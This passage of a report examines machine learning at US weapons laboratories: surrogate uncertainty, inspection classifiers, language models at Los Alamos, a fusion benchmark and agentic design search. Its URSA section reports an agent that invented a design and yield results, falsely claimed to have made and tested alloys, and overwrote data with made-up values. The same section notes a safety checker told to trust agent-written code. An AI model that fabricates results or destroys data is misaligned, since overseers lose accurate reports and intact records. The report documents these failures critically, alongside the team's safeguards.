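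### Catching unfamiliar inputs

If a surrogate's error bars can't be trusted far from its training data, it should at least flag unfamiliar inputs. The simplest way is to set a threshold on the spread of an ensemble's predictions. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a program for aircraft surveys of underground rock that sends a case to the full solver when five copies of the surrogate disagree by more than the threshold.

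This arrangement is sensible, but it loses much of the surrogate's speed. If a surrogate is a thousand times faster than the code and the alarm sends 5% of cases back to the code, the job is only about 20 times faster. If it sends back half, the job is twice as fast. The alarm will go off most often in studies of altered designs, where designers most want a surrogate.

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA made the most thorough recent test of such warnings. They trained networks on 3,252 fastback cars to predict air pressure and friction on the cars' surfaces. They used another 100 fastbacks to choose a fixed factor for each output by which to widen the error bars, then tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen car of an unfamiliar type had a higher average uncertainty than a randomly chosen fastback.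 A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | 95% band, fastbacks, uncorrected | Fastbacks, corrected | Estates, corrected | Spotting notchbacks | Spotting estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The correction worked almost perfectly on familiar cars and fairly well on estates. None of the methods could reliably distinguish a notchback from a fastback. That did little harm here because pressure errors on notchbacks were only about 4% to 5% larger, but a small change could matter much more near a point where performance drops sharply. For estates, the ensemble's pressure error grew by 35%, while its stated uncertainty grew by only 11%. Error grew faster than stated uncertainty with all three methods, and no fixed correction factor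 can correct for that.

Aircraft wings were a harder test, with training data that covered about 15 degrees of tilt and test cases up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. After correction, the Gaussian process's typical error in the new cases was 4.7 times as large as its error bars implied, while dropout's was twice as large as its own error bars implied. Dropout looks better partly because it was already inaccurate inside the training range and had less accuracy to lose. Warnings that a case was outside that range were more reliable than the error bars. The part of the Gaussian process's variance that reflects missing data distinguished angles outside the range from those inside it with a score of 0.91.

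In the plasma surrogate, a standard measure of the mismatch between stated and actual confidence rose from 0.031 on the older Alcator C-Mod machine to 0.089 in the most extreme simulated conditions for the newer SPARC. But the quarter of cases with the highest uncertainty had average errors almost six times as large as the quarter with the lowest, so the ranking was still useful for deciding which cases to check. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared methods outside their training data and found that a Gaussian process was the most accurate, but an ensemble gave better estimates of its own error.

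Error estimates can also mislead when designers need one number from a whole predicted field, such as the total energy released. In the car tests, Tangsali and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the ensemble's drag was 15 to 22 times larger when they calculated drag separately for each network than when they treated the errors at different points as independent. Errors at neighbouring points tend to have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. A laboratory that assumed independence could report far too small an uncertainty for the quantity that decides the margin, even if its error bars at each point were good.

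### Sorting inspection signals at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a more everyday use of machine learning in stewardship, sorting the electrical or other signals from component inspections. Technicians operate a component without destroying it and record a waveform. A classifier trained on expert-labelled waveforms then assigns each new one to a class, and the researchers want to know how far to trust each answer.

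Some of a surrogate's uncertainty, such as that from measurement noise, would remain even with more data and a better model, while the rest would shrink. Suppose an ensemble of ten classifiers gives a component, on average, a 50% chance of being sound. If all ten give 50%, the signals of good and bad parts probably overlap, and more training examples won't help much, though a cleaner measurement might. If five give 90% and five give 10%, the training data are insufficient to classify the component, and more labelled examples of that kind should help.

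Splitting the uncertainty into two kinds has the same weakness as the ensemble behind it. If all ten classifiers learned the same wrong rule, they might all give 95%, and both kinds of uncertainty would look small. The label "noise" can also be misleading. Tangsali and colleagues note that a simulation always gives the same output for the same input, so any "noise" left in a surrogate trained on simulations is a flaw in the surrogate.

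The Sandia team demonstrated its methods on public data. Rushdi, Acquesta and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, list practical difficulties such as noisy signals, wrong labels and very few examples per class. Their baseline method gives a new signal the class of the most similar training signal. With an average of 15 training examples per class, it misclassified 3.8% of one set of signals, and none after the team allowed for stretching in time. On a different set, with one training example per class, it misclassified about 16% to 18%.

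Rushdi and colleagues also tried a simple confidence score, which divides the distance to the nearest training signal by the distance to the nearest signal of each other class. A low ratio means that the competing class is much further away. The score can identify ambiguous signals but not unfamiliar ones. Distances of 2 and 10 give a ratio of 0.2, and so do distances of 20 and 100, although in the second case the signal resembles nothing in the training set and could come from a new kind of defect. Detecting new kinds of defects would have to involve the distance itself.

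Models can also be unreliable on new equipment. *Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) reports on classifiers that use seismic and acoustic data to monitor a machine that chops up nuclear fuel. On sensors that were not in the training data, the best models detected 53% to 86% of the events, and 53% to 69% of their detections were correct.

How accurate an error estimate must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Classification Using Support Vector Machines with Uncertainty Quantification*, Taylor, Neal and Acquesta consider the uncertainty of each prediction essential when engineers pass or fail parts from ageing hardware. Sandia National Laboratories' *Optimizing machine learning decisions with prediction uncertainty* describes a way to combine these uncertainties with the harm from each kind of error, and to check whether a model is qualified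 to make a prediction at all. If missing a bad part does 1,000 times as much harm as an extra manual inspection, an engineer should inspect any part with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad. A classifier with a few dozen examples cannot measure probabilities that small, so engineers can use it to decide which parts to inspect first but have little basis for using it to skip inspections.

### Validated uses, human review and the cost of waiting

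The official rule, set out in the 2023 strategy, is that high-consequence decisions require validated solutions or a human in the loop. Ahrens and colleagues want the rule to apply until researchers have dealt with bias and with the difficulty of explaining what models do. They also observe that much of industry does not check its models as rigorously as NNSA has to.

People can check some model outputs more directly than others. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections* describes software that highlights possible defects in images for an operator. The operator can inspect each highlighted spot, although defects that the software misses may get less attention than before. Without running the full code or doing an experiment, a designer who reviews a surrogate's prediction for an untested shape can only judge whether the number seems plausible.

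In the 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues also hope that, before experimental data are available, AI will help to reduce the design margins for the conditions a weapon has to withstand. This is in tension with the strategy's own rule, because nobody could have validated the error estimate at that stage, and a smaller margin would leave less room for it to be wrong.

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) reviews NNSA's options after exascale computers, which perform at least a quintillion calculations a second. The National Academies advised that NNSA can neither dismiss AI nor abandon traditional simulation for it. Physics codes should remain the core, with AI most likely in a complementary role, and NNSA should develop machine learning that gives the confidence its work requires. They also expected validation and uncertainty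 estimates to become more important as laboratories mix physics codes with learned models. This part of the advice still holds because, although AI has improved enormously since 2023, better networks do not supply the missing nuclear test data.

The same review gives reasons why NNSA can't just keep its old methods. The largest single calculations would take weeks to months even on an exascale machine, and estimating margins for the existing stockpile will require still more computing. Chip makers are designing mainly for AI and other commercial uses, and it was unclear whether the resulting low-precision processors would suit weapons codes.

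Some people at Sandia think caution has become a danger. Chrisma Jackson, a director in nuclear deterrence, told a summit there on AI for deterrence work that "not taking a risk is a risk," a remark aimed at colleagues reluctant to use AI. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* reports that more than 600 people took part. Tina Nenoff, who leads the laboratory's AI strategy, argued that facing two peer adversaries requires different ways of working, including faster production.

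Jackson's argument holds where the existing method is slow or unreliable. Sandia's operators need one to two years of training to find subtle defects through a microscope, and a fair trial would compare the software's misses with theirs rather than expect it to find every defect. The argument is weaker for certification, where the harm from delay is visible but an error shared by every network in an ensemble would stay hidden.

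A draft scheme from Sandia would accommodate both views. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes requirements that become stricter as the consequences of a decision and the model's influence on it increase. At the lowest level, the builders' own judgement would be enough. At the highest, where the model drives a high-consequence decision, the builders would have to justify rigorously why they need a model that people can't interpret. They could not make any significant assumption that it has learned scientifically reasonable relationships, and experts from outside the laboratory would review the work. Under such rules, a tool that drafts reports could go into use almost at once, while a surrogate whose output determined whether a margin was adequate would have to meet all the requirements.

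## What language models do for weapons scientists, and how accurately

Scientists can test a surrogate by running the physics code on the same inputs, but no code can check most of what a language model produces, such as a search result or a paragraph of physics. Either somebody checks each answer, or the laboratory measures how often the model gets that kind of answer wrong. Los Alamos put a commercial language model on its classified network in August 2025 and 14 months later published a broad test of such models on fusion physics.

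### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's "o-series" models on its Venado supercomputer. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Joshua Keating visited the laboratory a year later for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). He reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a model called o3. With these weights, the laboratory can run o3 on its own machine, cut off from the internet.

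Scientists first used o3 for research of all kinds. Los Alamos National Laboratory then moved its Venado computer to a classified network, and on 28 August 2025 it announced that o3 was running there for national security work. Staff at all three weapons laboratories share Venado and ask the model questions from their desktop computers. Moving Venado cut off some unclassified projects, which is one big reason for the laboratory's two newer machines, Mission and Vision.

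It is hard to tell which model Venado runs now. In its version of the August announcement, NNSA (2025) mentioned only "o-series" models. According to Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future*, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, mentioned advanced ChatGPT models that December without naming one. In August 2026, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had opened its GPT-5.6 models to government users. But it did so through ChatGPT Enterprise, an online service that a closed network can't reach. In June, NNSA (2026) opened a classified cloud with Amazon to hold its first Genesis Mission work, again without naming a language model.

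Livermore had chosen a different supplier, Anthropic, which in 2025 made its chatbot Claude available to the laboratory's entire staff after a pilot, FedScoop reported. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase Claude out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, among the places affected. NNSA told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, only that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. The department did not answer when FedScoop asked about its plans. A Claude model still appears in a Los Alamos study from October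 2026, after the six months had run out, though the laboratory's partners at NVIDIA may have run it.

The episode showed that a laboratory relying on a commercial model can lose it over a dispute unrelated to the laboratory's science. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory is not leading.

### Searching the archive

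The best-documented use is Terrier, a search tool that Los Alamos has deployed on its classified network. According to *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026), Terrier relies on a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and the links between them. Staff began building the graph by interviewing experts, and then had to attach each document to it. They calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of paper documents. Older text-recognition software was faster but misread many pages, so it indexed documents wrongly. In the past two years, the team has rescanned documents with better software and used language models to summarise them and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review.

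A scientist can now ask Terrier a question about weapons design or production, get results from the relevant documents, and ask follow-up questions. Terrier covers more than two million documents, probably a small part of Los Alamos's tens of millions of records. The documents include production records from the closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made most of the country's plutonium pits. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says its staff still use those records to make better-informed decisions.

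Document search is a sensible place to start, because scientists can open and read the documents Terrier finds. A wrong result wastes a few minutes, but a missing report is more serious because nothing on the screen shows that it was missed. If a question has five relevant reports and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one independently, it will find all five only 59% of the time. Bartman doesn't report how much Terrier misses, but the laboratory could measure this by asking questions for which experts already know every relevant report.

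A planned part of the Genesis Mission would extend this kind of search to the results of old nuclear tests and classified experiments, and to unclassified research that survives only in handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* quotes Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, who had no doubt that the archive contains interesting things nobody has found yet.

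### Code, inspections and plutonium

Researchers are testing how well language models translate old code. Many scientific programs are in Fortran, a language from the 1950s, and laboratories want versions that run well on modern graphics processors. Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Los Alamos, studied this in *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (2025) because nobody had thoroughly measured how well the models do it. In *From Legacy to Portable*, another Los Alamos team, Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, used a set of cooperating agents to translate standard benchmark programs and then speed them up. This took hours and cost a few dollars, but the team had not yet tested correctness beyond benchmarks. In March 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory thought a reliable method might be ready to share across the laboratory within a few years.

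Code is easier to check than prose, because programmers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. But they can compare results only for the inputs they try, so they could miss a mistake in a branch of the program that runs only under rare conditions. A weapons code will often have to simulate rare conditions.

No laboratory appears to have reported using a language model to summarise inspection findings. Terrier's summaries of old documents are the closest reported use. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said in August 2025 that the agency was already using AI to analyse diagnostic data, but she was referring to AI in general.

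Accounts differ on whether Venado is already assisting research on plutonium ageing. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported in 2025 that it was. The official announcement says only that Venado "will be used" for this research, so it is safer to describe the use as planned. A language model could plausibly help by finding old measurements or writing programs to analyse new ones, but it can't replace the measurements.

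### A test of 250 fusion questions

Because weapons questions are secret, Los Alamos and NVIDIA tested language models on laser fusion. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 250 question-and-answer pairs from fusion experts for *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*. Two researchers reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by rewording the question or adding context. The set has 73 questions that need an explanation, 64 numerical calculations, 60 symbolic derivations, 52 questions that ask for an equation, and one multiple-choice question.

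The team asked 22 models every question three times, for a total of 16,500 answers. The models had no internet access and no literature to consult. Software first gave a zero to any answer that was empty, cut off or a refusal. Numerical answers then had to be within a tolerance of the right value, and a computer-algebra program tested whether formulas that looked different were equal. Finally, three language models (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra) marked each answer without knowing which model had written it.

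For a calculation, the judges gave 55% of the marks for the value, 20% for the method, 15% for the units and 10% for stating assumptions and uncertainty. The team took the median of the three judges' scores. If at least two judges found a critical error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, the answer could score no more than 40 out of 100, even if the final number was right.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 69.2. The last two rows of the table show Prospero, which Los Alamos and NVIDIA trained for fusion, and the model they started from. The overall scores for these two models are calculated from their scores by question type.

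| Model | Overall | Explanation | Derivation | Equation | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 64.4 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| Prospero | about 40 | 51.7 | 39.5 | 46.1 | 23.2 |
| Prospero's base model | about 30 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 18.8 |

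Calculations were the hardest type of question for every model. The judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model, so at most 42% of any model's answers were free of them. Claude's average score of 58.9 for calculations is higher than the percentage it got right because a flawed answer can still earn up to 40 points.

Scores also vary by subject, which the averages don't show. The highest score by any model was 88.9 on plasma equations, though that area had only 14 questions, compared with 58.3 on hydrodynamics and 55.0 on fusion concepts. Textbook equations have settled answers, while questions in the other two areas more often require deciding which physics matters, which is closer to a weapons scientist's daily work. One model, Muse Glimmer, scored 70.1 on derivations but 34.1 on explanations, so a laboratory that chose it for its algebra could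 get poor explanations of the physics.

Frontier models released since then would probably score higher, and Radha and colleagues warn that rankings like this do not last. They list no score for o3, which is older than GPT-5.4 and is the only model that Los Alamos has publicly confirmed is on Venado. They also do not report how a physicist would do without books or a calculator, so it is difficult to say whether 69 is a good score.

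### How far to trust the judges

Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also among the models being judged. Hiding the names may not fully prevent a model from favouring answers written in its own style. This bias can't have had a large effect on the top three places, because all three judges put the same models there in the same order, and GPT-5.4 ranked itself third.

Individual marks are less certain than the ranking. Any two judges agreed on the marks 60% to 76% of the time, and on whether an answer contained a critical error 82% to 88% of the time. When two judges disagree about a critical error, one of them is wrong, so at least some of the flags behind the 58% to 71% figure are open to question. In one case, Mistral gave full marks to an answer in which the other two judges correctly found a serious physics error. Using the median excluded Mistral's mark, but it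 does not help when two of the three judges make the same mistake.

The scientists checked the judges on ten questions, one from each subject area, and agreed with all 30 judgements. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the 30 judgements were independent, a judge that was wrong almost 10% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing the check. They weren't independent, because three came from each question. A check of a few hundred answers, including many on which the judges disagreed, would give much better evidence about the error rate.

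Another limit is that the questions lean towards established physics, because experts tend to write ones that have known answers. The team gives out the questions only on request, which makes it less likely that the models were trained on them.

### Two harder problems

A chatbot without a calculator is at an unnecessary disadvantage in arithmetic. Radha and colleagues also set two longer problems, on which they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, with more help.

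In the first problem, a light fluid pushes against a heavy one, and the boundary between them has a ripple with an amplitude of 1 micrometre and a wavelength of 100 micrometres. The task is to find the amplitude after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds. Because of the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, a small ripple grows almost exponentially, but the growth slows to a roughly constant speed once the amplitude reaches about a tenth of the wavelength. The formula for small ripples correctly gives 2.6 micrometres at 1 nanosecond, but at 3.3 nanoseconds it gives 100 micrometres, about three times the 33 micrometres obtained by allowing for the slowdown.

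None of the four leading models calculated the later value correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the ripple had grown too large for the formula to apply, but GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra did not address this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the formula's limit better when it had extra documents, but still did not calculate the value correctly. It got the answer right after the scientists rewrote the question to mention that the growth changes form.

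The model could do the mathematics, so a scientist who knows the physics can save time by giving it the right hint. But a scientist who had also forgotten the slowdown would have received an answer to the wrong problem, stated with confidence. A model that needs such hints therefore offers little protection against overlooked physics.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the second problem, which was to find the conditions under which fusion in a plasma of protons and boron could sustain itself. Energy researchers like this reaction because it produces no neutrons. The model had three references and could write and run Python programs. It derived the ignition condition, wrote the program and corrected its own numerical work. Its reaction rates were within 2.44% of the values it read from a published graph. It also pointed out that the supplied formula for radiation losses left out relativistic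 effects, which would matter at the electrons' speeds.

Fusion scientists read the whole output and found it consistent with the assumptions they had supplied. It left out some physics, including a full treatment of how electrons and ions exchange energy, though it noted that gap. One unscored success can't be compared with 250 marked questions, but it suggests that tools correct much of the weakness in arithmetic. The scientists found the output dense and hard to interpret, so checking it took expert time, which the benchmark scores don't include.

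### Prospero

Prospero began as an open model with 49 billion parameters that NVIDIA had adapted from Meta's Llama. The two partners first continued its training on about 1.3 million scientific documents, selected using fusion keywords. In this stage, a model absorbs the vocabulary and facts of the field by learning to predict the next word. They then trained it on about a million questions with worked answers, about 180,000 of them on fusion and the rest on mathematics and other sciences.

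Gibson (2026) reports in *When AI meets fusion* that a different language model wrote the fusion questions. Scientists reviewed a sample of 650, rewrote many and kept only 450, so machine-written training material evidently needs heavy editing.

The model initially got worse at general science as it was trained on more fusion papers, leaving more questions unanswered on a standard graduate-level test. Training on a broad set of questions restored its performance, and the final version outscored the original on that test too.

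On the 250 fusion questions, Prospero scored 10.7 points more than its base model but stayed well below all four leading models. It improved on 169 questions and got worse on 53. It explained physics much better than the base model but gained only 4.4 points on calculations. Prospero gave the correct ratio of the electrical force to the gravitational force between two protons, while the base model was wrong by eleven powers of ten. On another question, the base model correctly answered 42 joules, while Prospero left the unit unclear and suggested megajoules.

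Radha and colleagues do not know which stage of training produced the gain, because they never trained the model on the questions and answers without the papers. They also note that published papers favour successful experiments, so the model learns little from failures. Its claims are hard to trace to a source, and new experiments may contradict what it has learned. They advise laboratories to test existing models, and to try giving them documents, before paying for this kind of training. That advice seems sound for public fusion science, because several general models score at least 18 points higher than Prospero.

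Special training may matter more for classified work, because the general models presumably learned a lot of fusion physics from public papers but cannot have learned much from secret ones. Radha and colleagues think it very likely that such training will matter for proprietary subjects. Continuing the work at Los Alamos could also take Prospero from answering questions to automated design. Gibson reports that the ultimate test will be for Prospero to design a new fusion experiment and then improve on the result.

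### Giving the model documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, which Terrier also uses, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use them in its answer without any change to its weights. Updating such a system only requires adding documents, and users can see where a claim came from.

Radha and colleagues repeated the 250 questions with two retrieval systems, Los Alamos's own research agent URSA and a program called Open Deep Research.

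| Model | No documents | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, gained about 14 points, mainly because it made fewer critical errors. GPT-5.4's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because the model already knew most of what the documents contained, and because finding a formula doesn't help much when the hard part is applying it.

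Gemma 4 improved more from retrieved documents than Prospero did from its extra training, and it scored higher in the end. The two started from different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods. A fairer test would give Prospero's base model the same documents. Still, retrieval takes far fewer resources to try.

Frontier models may still need retrieval for weapons work, even though GPT-5.4 gained nothing significant from it on public physics that it had probably seen in training. Asked about a classified test report, GPT-5.4 would be more like Gemma 4, because it would lack facts that only the documents can supply. The Los Alamos results therefore support using retrieval in Terrier more strongly than GPT-5.4's flat scores suggest, but only a test on classified questions would settle the matter. Someone must also decide whether the documents are right, since old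 reports can contradict each other.

### What scientists say about using it

The people Keating met at Los Alamos were enthusiastic. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing there, told Vox that demand for the OpenAI model was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Others described using AI to suggest compounds and materials to test. They were most excited that AI works quickly and without breaks.

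These accounts are good evidence that scientists find the tools useful, but they contain no error rates. They also mix different kinds of computing. Grider describes giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blowing it up a thousand different ways, but this is physics simulation, which the laboratory did long before it had a chatbot. Some of the promise in Vox's report therefore comes from simulation rather than language models.

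Language models can be in high demand even though they often make mistakes. A model whose suggestions for new materials are wrong nine times out of ten can still be useful if the laboratory can test ten of them cheaply. A model with the same error rate would be useless for calculations that go straight into an assessment. Dependence on the models is a concern mainly because people tend to check a familiar tool less carefully, and the models' mistakes in the fusion test were often ones that only a specialist would notice.

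Herbert Lin warned Scientific American that many people think AI is "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was talking mainly about judging whether an attack is under way, when there may be only minutes to decide. Weapons scientists are in a much better position to use a fallible source because they usually have months to check it and colleagues who can repeat the work, but this helps only if someone does the checking. Some at Los Alamos also seem unwilling to treat AI as an oracle. The physicist Alex Scheinker called it "just more math", and Radha told Gibson that scientists have to "keep it honest".

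Doing so takes people who know the physics well enough to spot an answer that is wrong by a factor of three. Scientists have traditionally learned this by doing routine work for senior colleagues, and AI can now do much of that work. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that the laboratory will have to be "intentional" about training the next generation. Giving the routine work to AI could worsen the shortage of experienced people that the National Research Council feared in 2009.

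## Automated design search, from optimisers to language-model agents

Designers spend much of their time trying variations on a design, and they were automating some of this work before language models arrived. An automated search needs an objective (a number that measures how good a design is), constraints such as a limit on laser energy, a simulator to predict how each design performs, and a rule for choosing the next design to try.

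The rule matters because there are far too many combinations to try them all, as in an uncertainty study. LLNL's *Breaking the ICE* (2024) describes ICECap, a project that adjusted 17 quantities in a laser-fusion target at once, using only a few hundred simulations. The program changed the timing of a laser pulse and thickened the capsule's outer layer. People had already made both changes separately in real experiments, so the result is good evidence that automated search finds sensible designs but weaker evidence that it finds new ones.

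### Bayesian optimisation on a small problem

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each trial is expensive. Laser fusion is one, since researchers typically get 5 to 10 shots a day on only a few days a year, according to Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*. The program fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried design, the model gives an expected result m and a standard deviation σ. A common rule is to try the design with the highest expected improvement:

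EI = (m − b) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), where Z = (m − b) / σ

Here b is the best result so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at Z. EI is the average amount by which the trial would beat b, counting any worse result as zero.

Suppose a designer can set one parameter, x, anywhere from 0 to 10. Three simulations gave results of 45 at x = 1, 60 at x = 4 and 48 at x = 9. The Gaussian process has a baseline of 50 and a typical variation of 10, and the result changes noticeably when x changes by 1. The designer considers three values of x for the next simulation.

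| Next trial | Expected result | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4.1 | 60.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| x = 5 | 56.1 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| x = 6.5 | 50.4 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

A tiny step from the best run will almost certainly give about 60 again, so there is little to gain. In the unexplored gap at 6.5, the predicted result is mediocre but so uncertain that a large improvement is possible. The best choice is x = 5, which is close enough to the best run to be promising and far enough away to be uncertain.

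Now suppose x = 5 gives only 55. The program next tries x = 3, on the other side of the best run, and gets 54. Little uncertainty remains around x = 4, and the expected improvement is now highest in the gap, where it reaches about 0.7 near x = 7. The program has automatically switched from improving a known design to exploring.

### What a language model adds

An ordinary optimiser has no information about what its variables represent. A person has to choose them and their ranges, write the simulation's input files, launch the jobs and extract a number from the results. A language-model agent can do most of this from a plain-language request. It edits the input files, launches the runs, reads the resulting plots and proposes the next trial. It can also start from what it has read about similar designs.

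Livermore showed an early version of its Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) in the summer of 2025. The team had further trained an open-source model on the manual for its physics code, according to *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025). Given a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a request in ordinary English, the model wrote the full simulation input and ran thousands of variations.

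Jon Belof, who leads the project, says in NEI Magazine's *AI speeds up fusion target design* that designers could in principle pursue hundreds or thousands of design concepts at once instead of three or four. The demonstration doesn't go that far, because its thousands of designs were all variations on one drawing and therefore a single concept.

### URSA against Bayesian optimisation

In *URSA* (June 2025), Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues at Los Alamos compared their agent with an ordinary optimiser. They asked the agent to design a laser-fusion capsule that would release as many neutrons as possible in a one-dimensional simulation. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed a starting design after a debate between copies of the model playing critic and competitor. Another OpenAI model, o1, then ran the code, and the team told it ten times to find a design with a higher yield.

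The agent's first design produced no yield, but it came close to the best achievable yield in fewer than ten runs. Bayesian optimisation needed 47 runs to do as well in the best of four attempts starting from ten random designs. The team reports that it needed 65 runs when it started from 50 random designs, but the same account describes 18 runs after the first 50, which makes 68. The team repeated the agent's search twice with o4-mini and o3, again with good results.

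The comparison favoured the agent. Its instructions contained the full text of a published paper on designing this kind of capsule, and mentioned a yield that it should be able to exceed. The optimiser had neither. Grosskopf and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning explains the difference, but the extra information might explain much of it. A fairer test would give the optimiser the agent's first few designs, or use the same paper to narrow its search ranges. Being able to use a paper is still a real advantage, since most design problems in a mature field have a published literature, but the result is little evidence of how the agent would perform on a problem without one.

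Grosskopf and colleagues were unusually open about failures during development. Once, when the link to the physics code was broken, the agent noted that it couldn't run the code, then wrote a report with an invented optimal design and a plausible but invented curve of rising yields. In another project it repeatedly and falsely claimed to have made and tested metal alloys. It also overwrote a data file with made-up values after hitting an error, and the original could be recovered only because there was a backup.

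These failures are worse than a bad design because a reader who looks only at the final report cannot see them. The team recommends keeping logs that don't depend on the language model, and running such agents away from important data with as few permissions as possible. These precautions seem like the minimum. In URSA, a model checks whether each command is safe before it runs, but that model is instructed to assume that Python programs are safe because they come from a trusted source, even though the agent writes many of them itself.

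### MADA's twenty out of twenty

Livermore reported a longer search with MADA in October 2025. The agent varied the thicknesses of five capsule layers, running 20 designs in each round. It then checked a plot for each design to see whether the fuel had crossed a threshold for ignition. In the first round, one design crossed it and eight returned no result, probably because the solver failed. The agent then concentrated on designs close to the successful one. In the second round 15 of the 20 designs crossed the threshold, and by the ninth round all 20 did.

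The perfect score is partly due to the agent having searched only a small region around a good design. In the last round, none of the five thicknesses varied over more than about a tenth of its permitted range, and together the designs occupied less than a millionth of the permitted space. Almost any search that settles around a good design will end with a series of successes.

The ranking of the final designs is also doubtful. The agent named one of them the best overall, but when it reran the same inputs in the last round, the measure of fuel compression was 14% lower. A physics code should give the same output for the same inputs, so the agent may have misread a plot. The differences between the other final designs were about as small as this discrepancy.

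The Livermore team says a traditional optimiser would also have succeeded. The team values the agent for being easy to steer and for explaining its choices, which are better reasons to use it than its twenty-out-of-twenty result.

### What the 2026 studies add

*An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) later used URSA to run atom-by-atom simulations of materials. The more informative follow-up for design is *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, in which Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) tested MADA on instabilities that can spoil a fusion capsule.

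One of its tests compared MADA, running on o3, with 100 searches by a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the objective. Both used a surrogate that predicts how ripples on a metal surface grow after a shock. When the goal was to minimise the growth, MADA found the best answer in all five attempts, each within 40 trials, while many of the standard searches got stuck on worse ones. This answer was predictable without a search, however, because a flat surface has no ripples to grow. When asked to maximise the growth, MADA settled on the same answer each time and suggested that it might be close to the maximum, but some of the standard searches found a higher value.

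In a larger test, MADA used GPT-5.4 to manage about 1,800 simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one. After 200 initial runs, it picked the two best designs and proposed refining each, as well as swapping the type of initial ripple between them in case the good results depended on the combination. One of these swaps was the smallest study, at 60 runs, and produced the best design, with 27% less mixing than the best of the first 200. The swap was a sensible experiment, but Menon and colleagues did not run an ordinary optimiser on the same problem, and one that handles several types of ripple might have found the combination in fewer runs.

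Their most useful lesson was that fully autonomous agents wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. The team therefore required a person to approve each new study. They also reduced errors by giving agents narrow tools, such as one that only submits jobs, and by checking inputs before each run. The clearest gain was in labour, as a 40-design study took about 40 minutes, whereas the team estimates that an expert setting up the runs by hand would typically need days.

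### How a search exploits errors in its simulator

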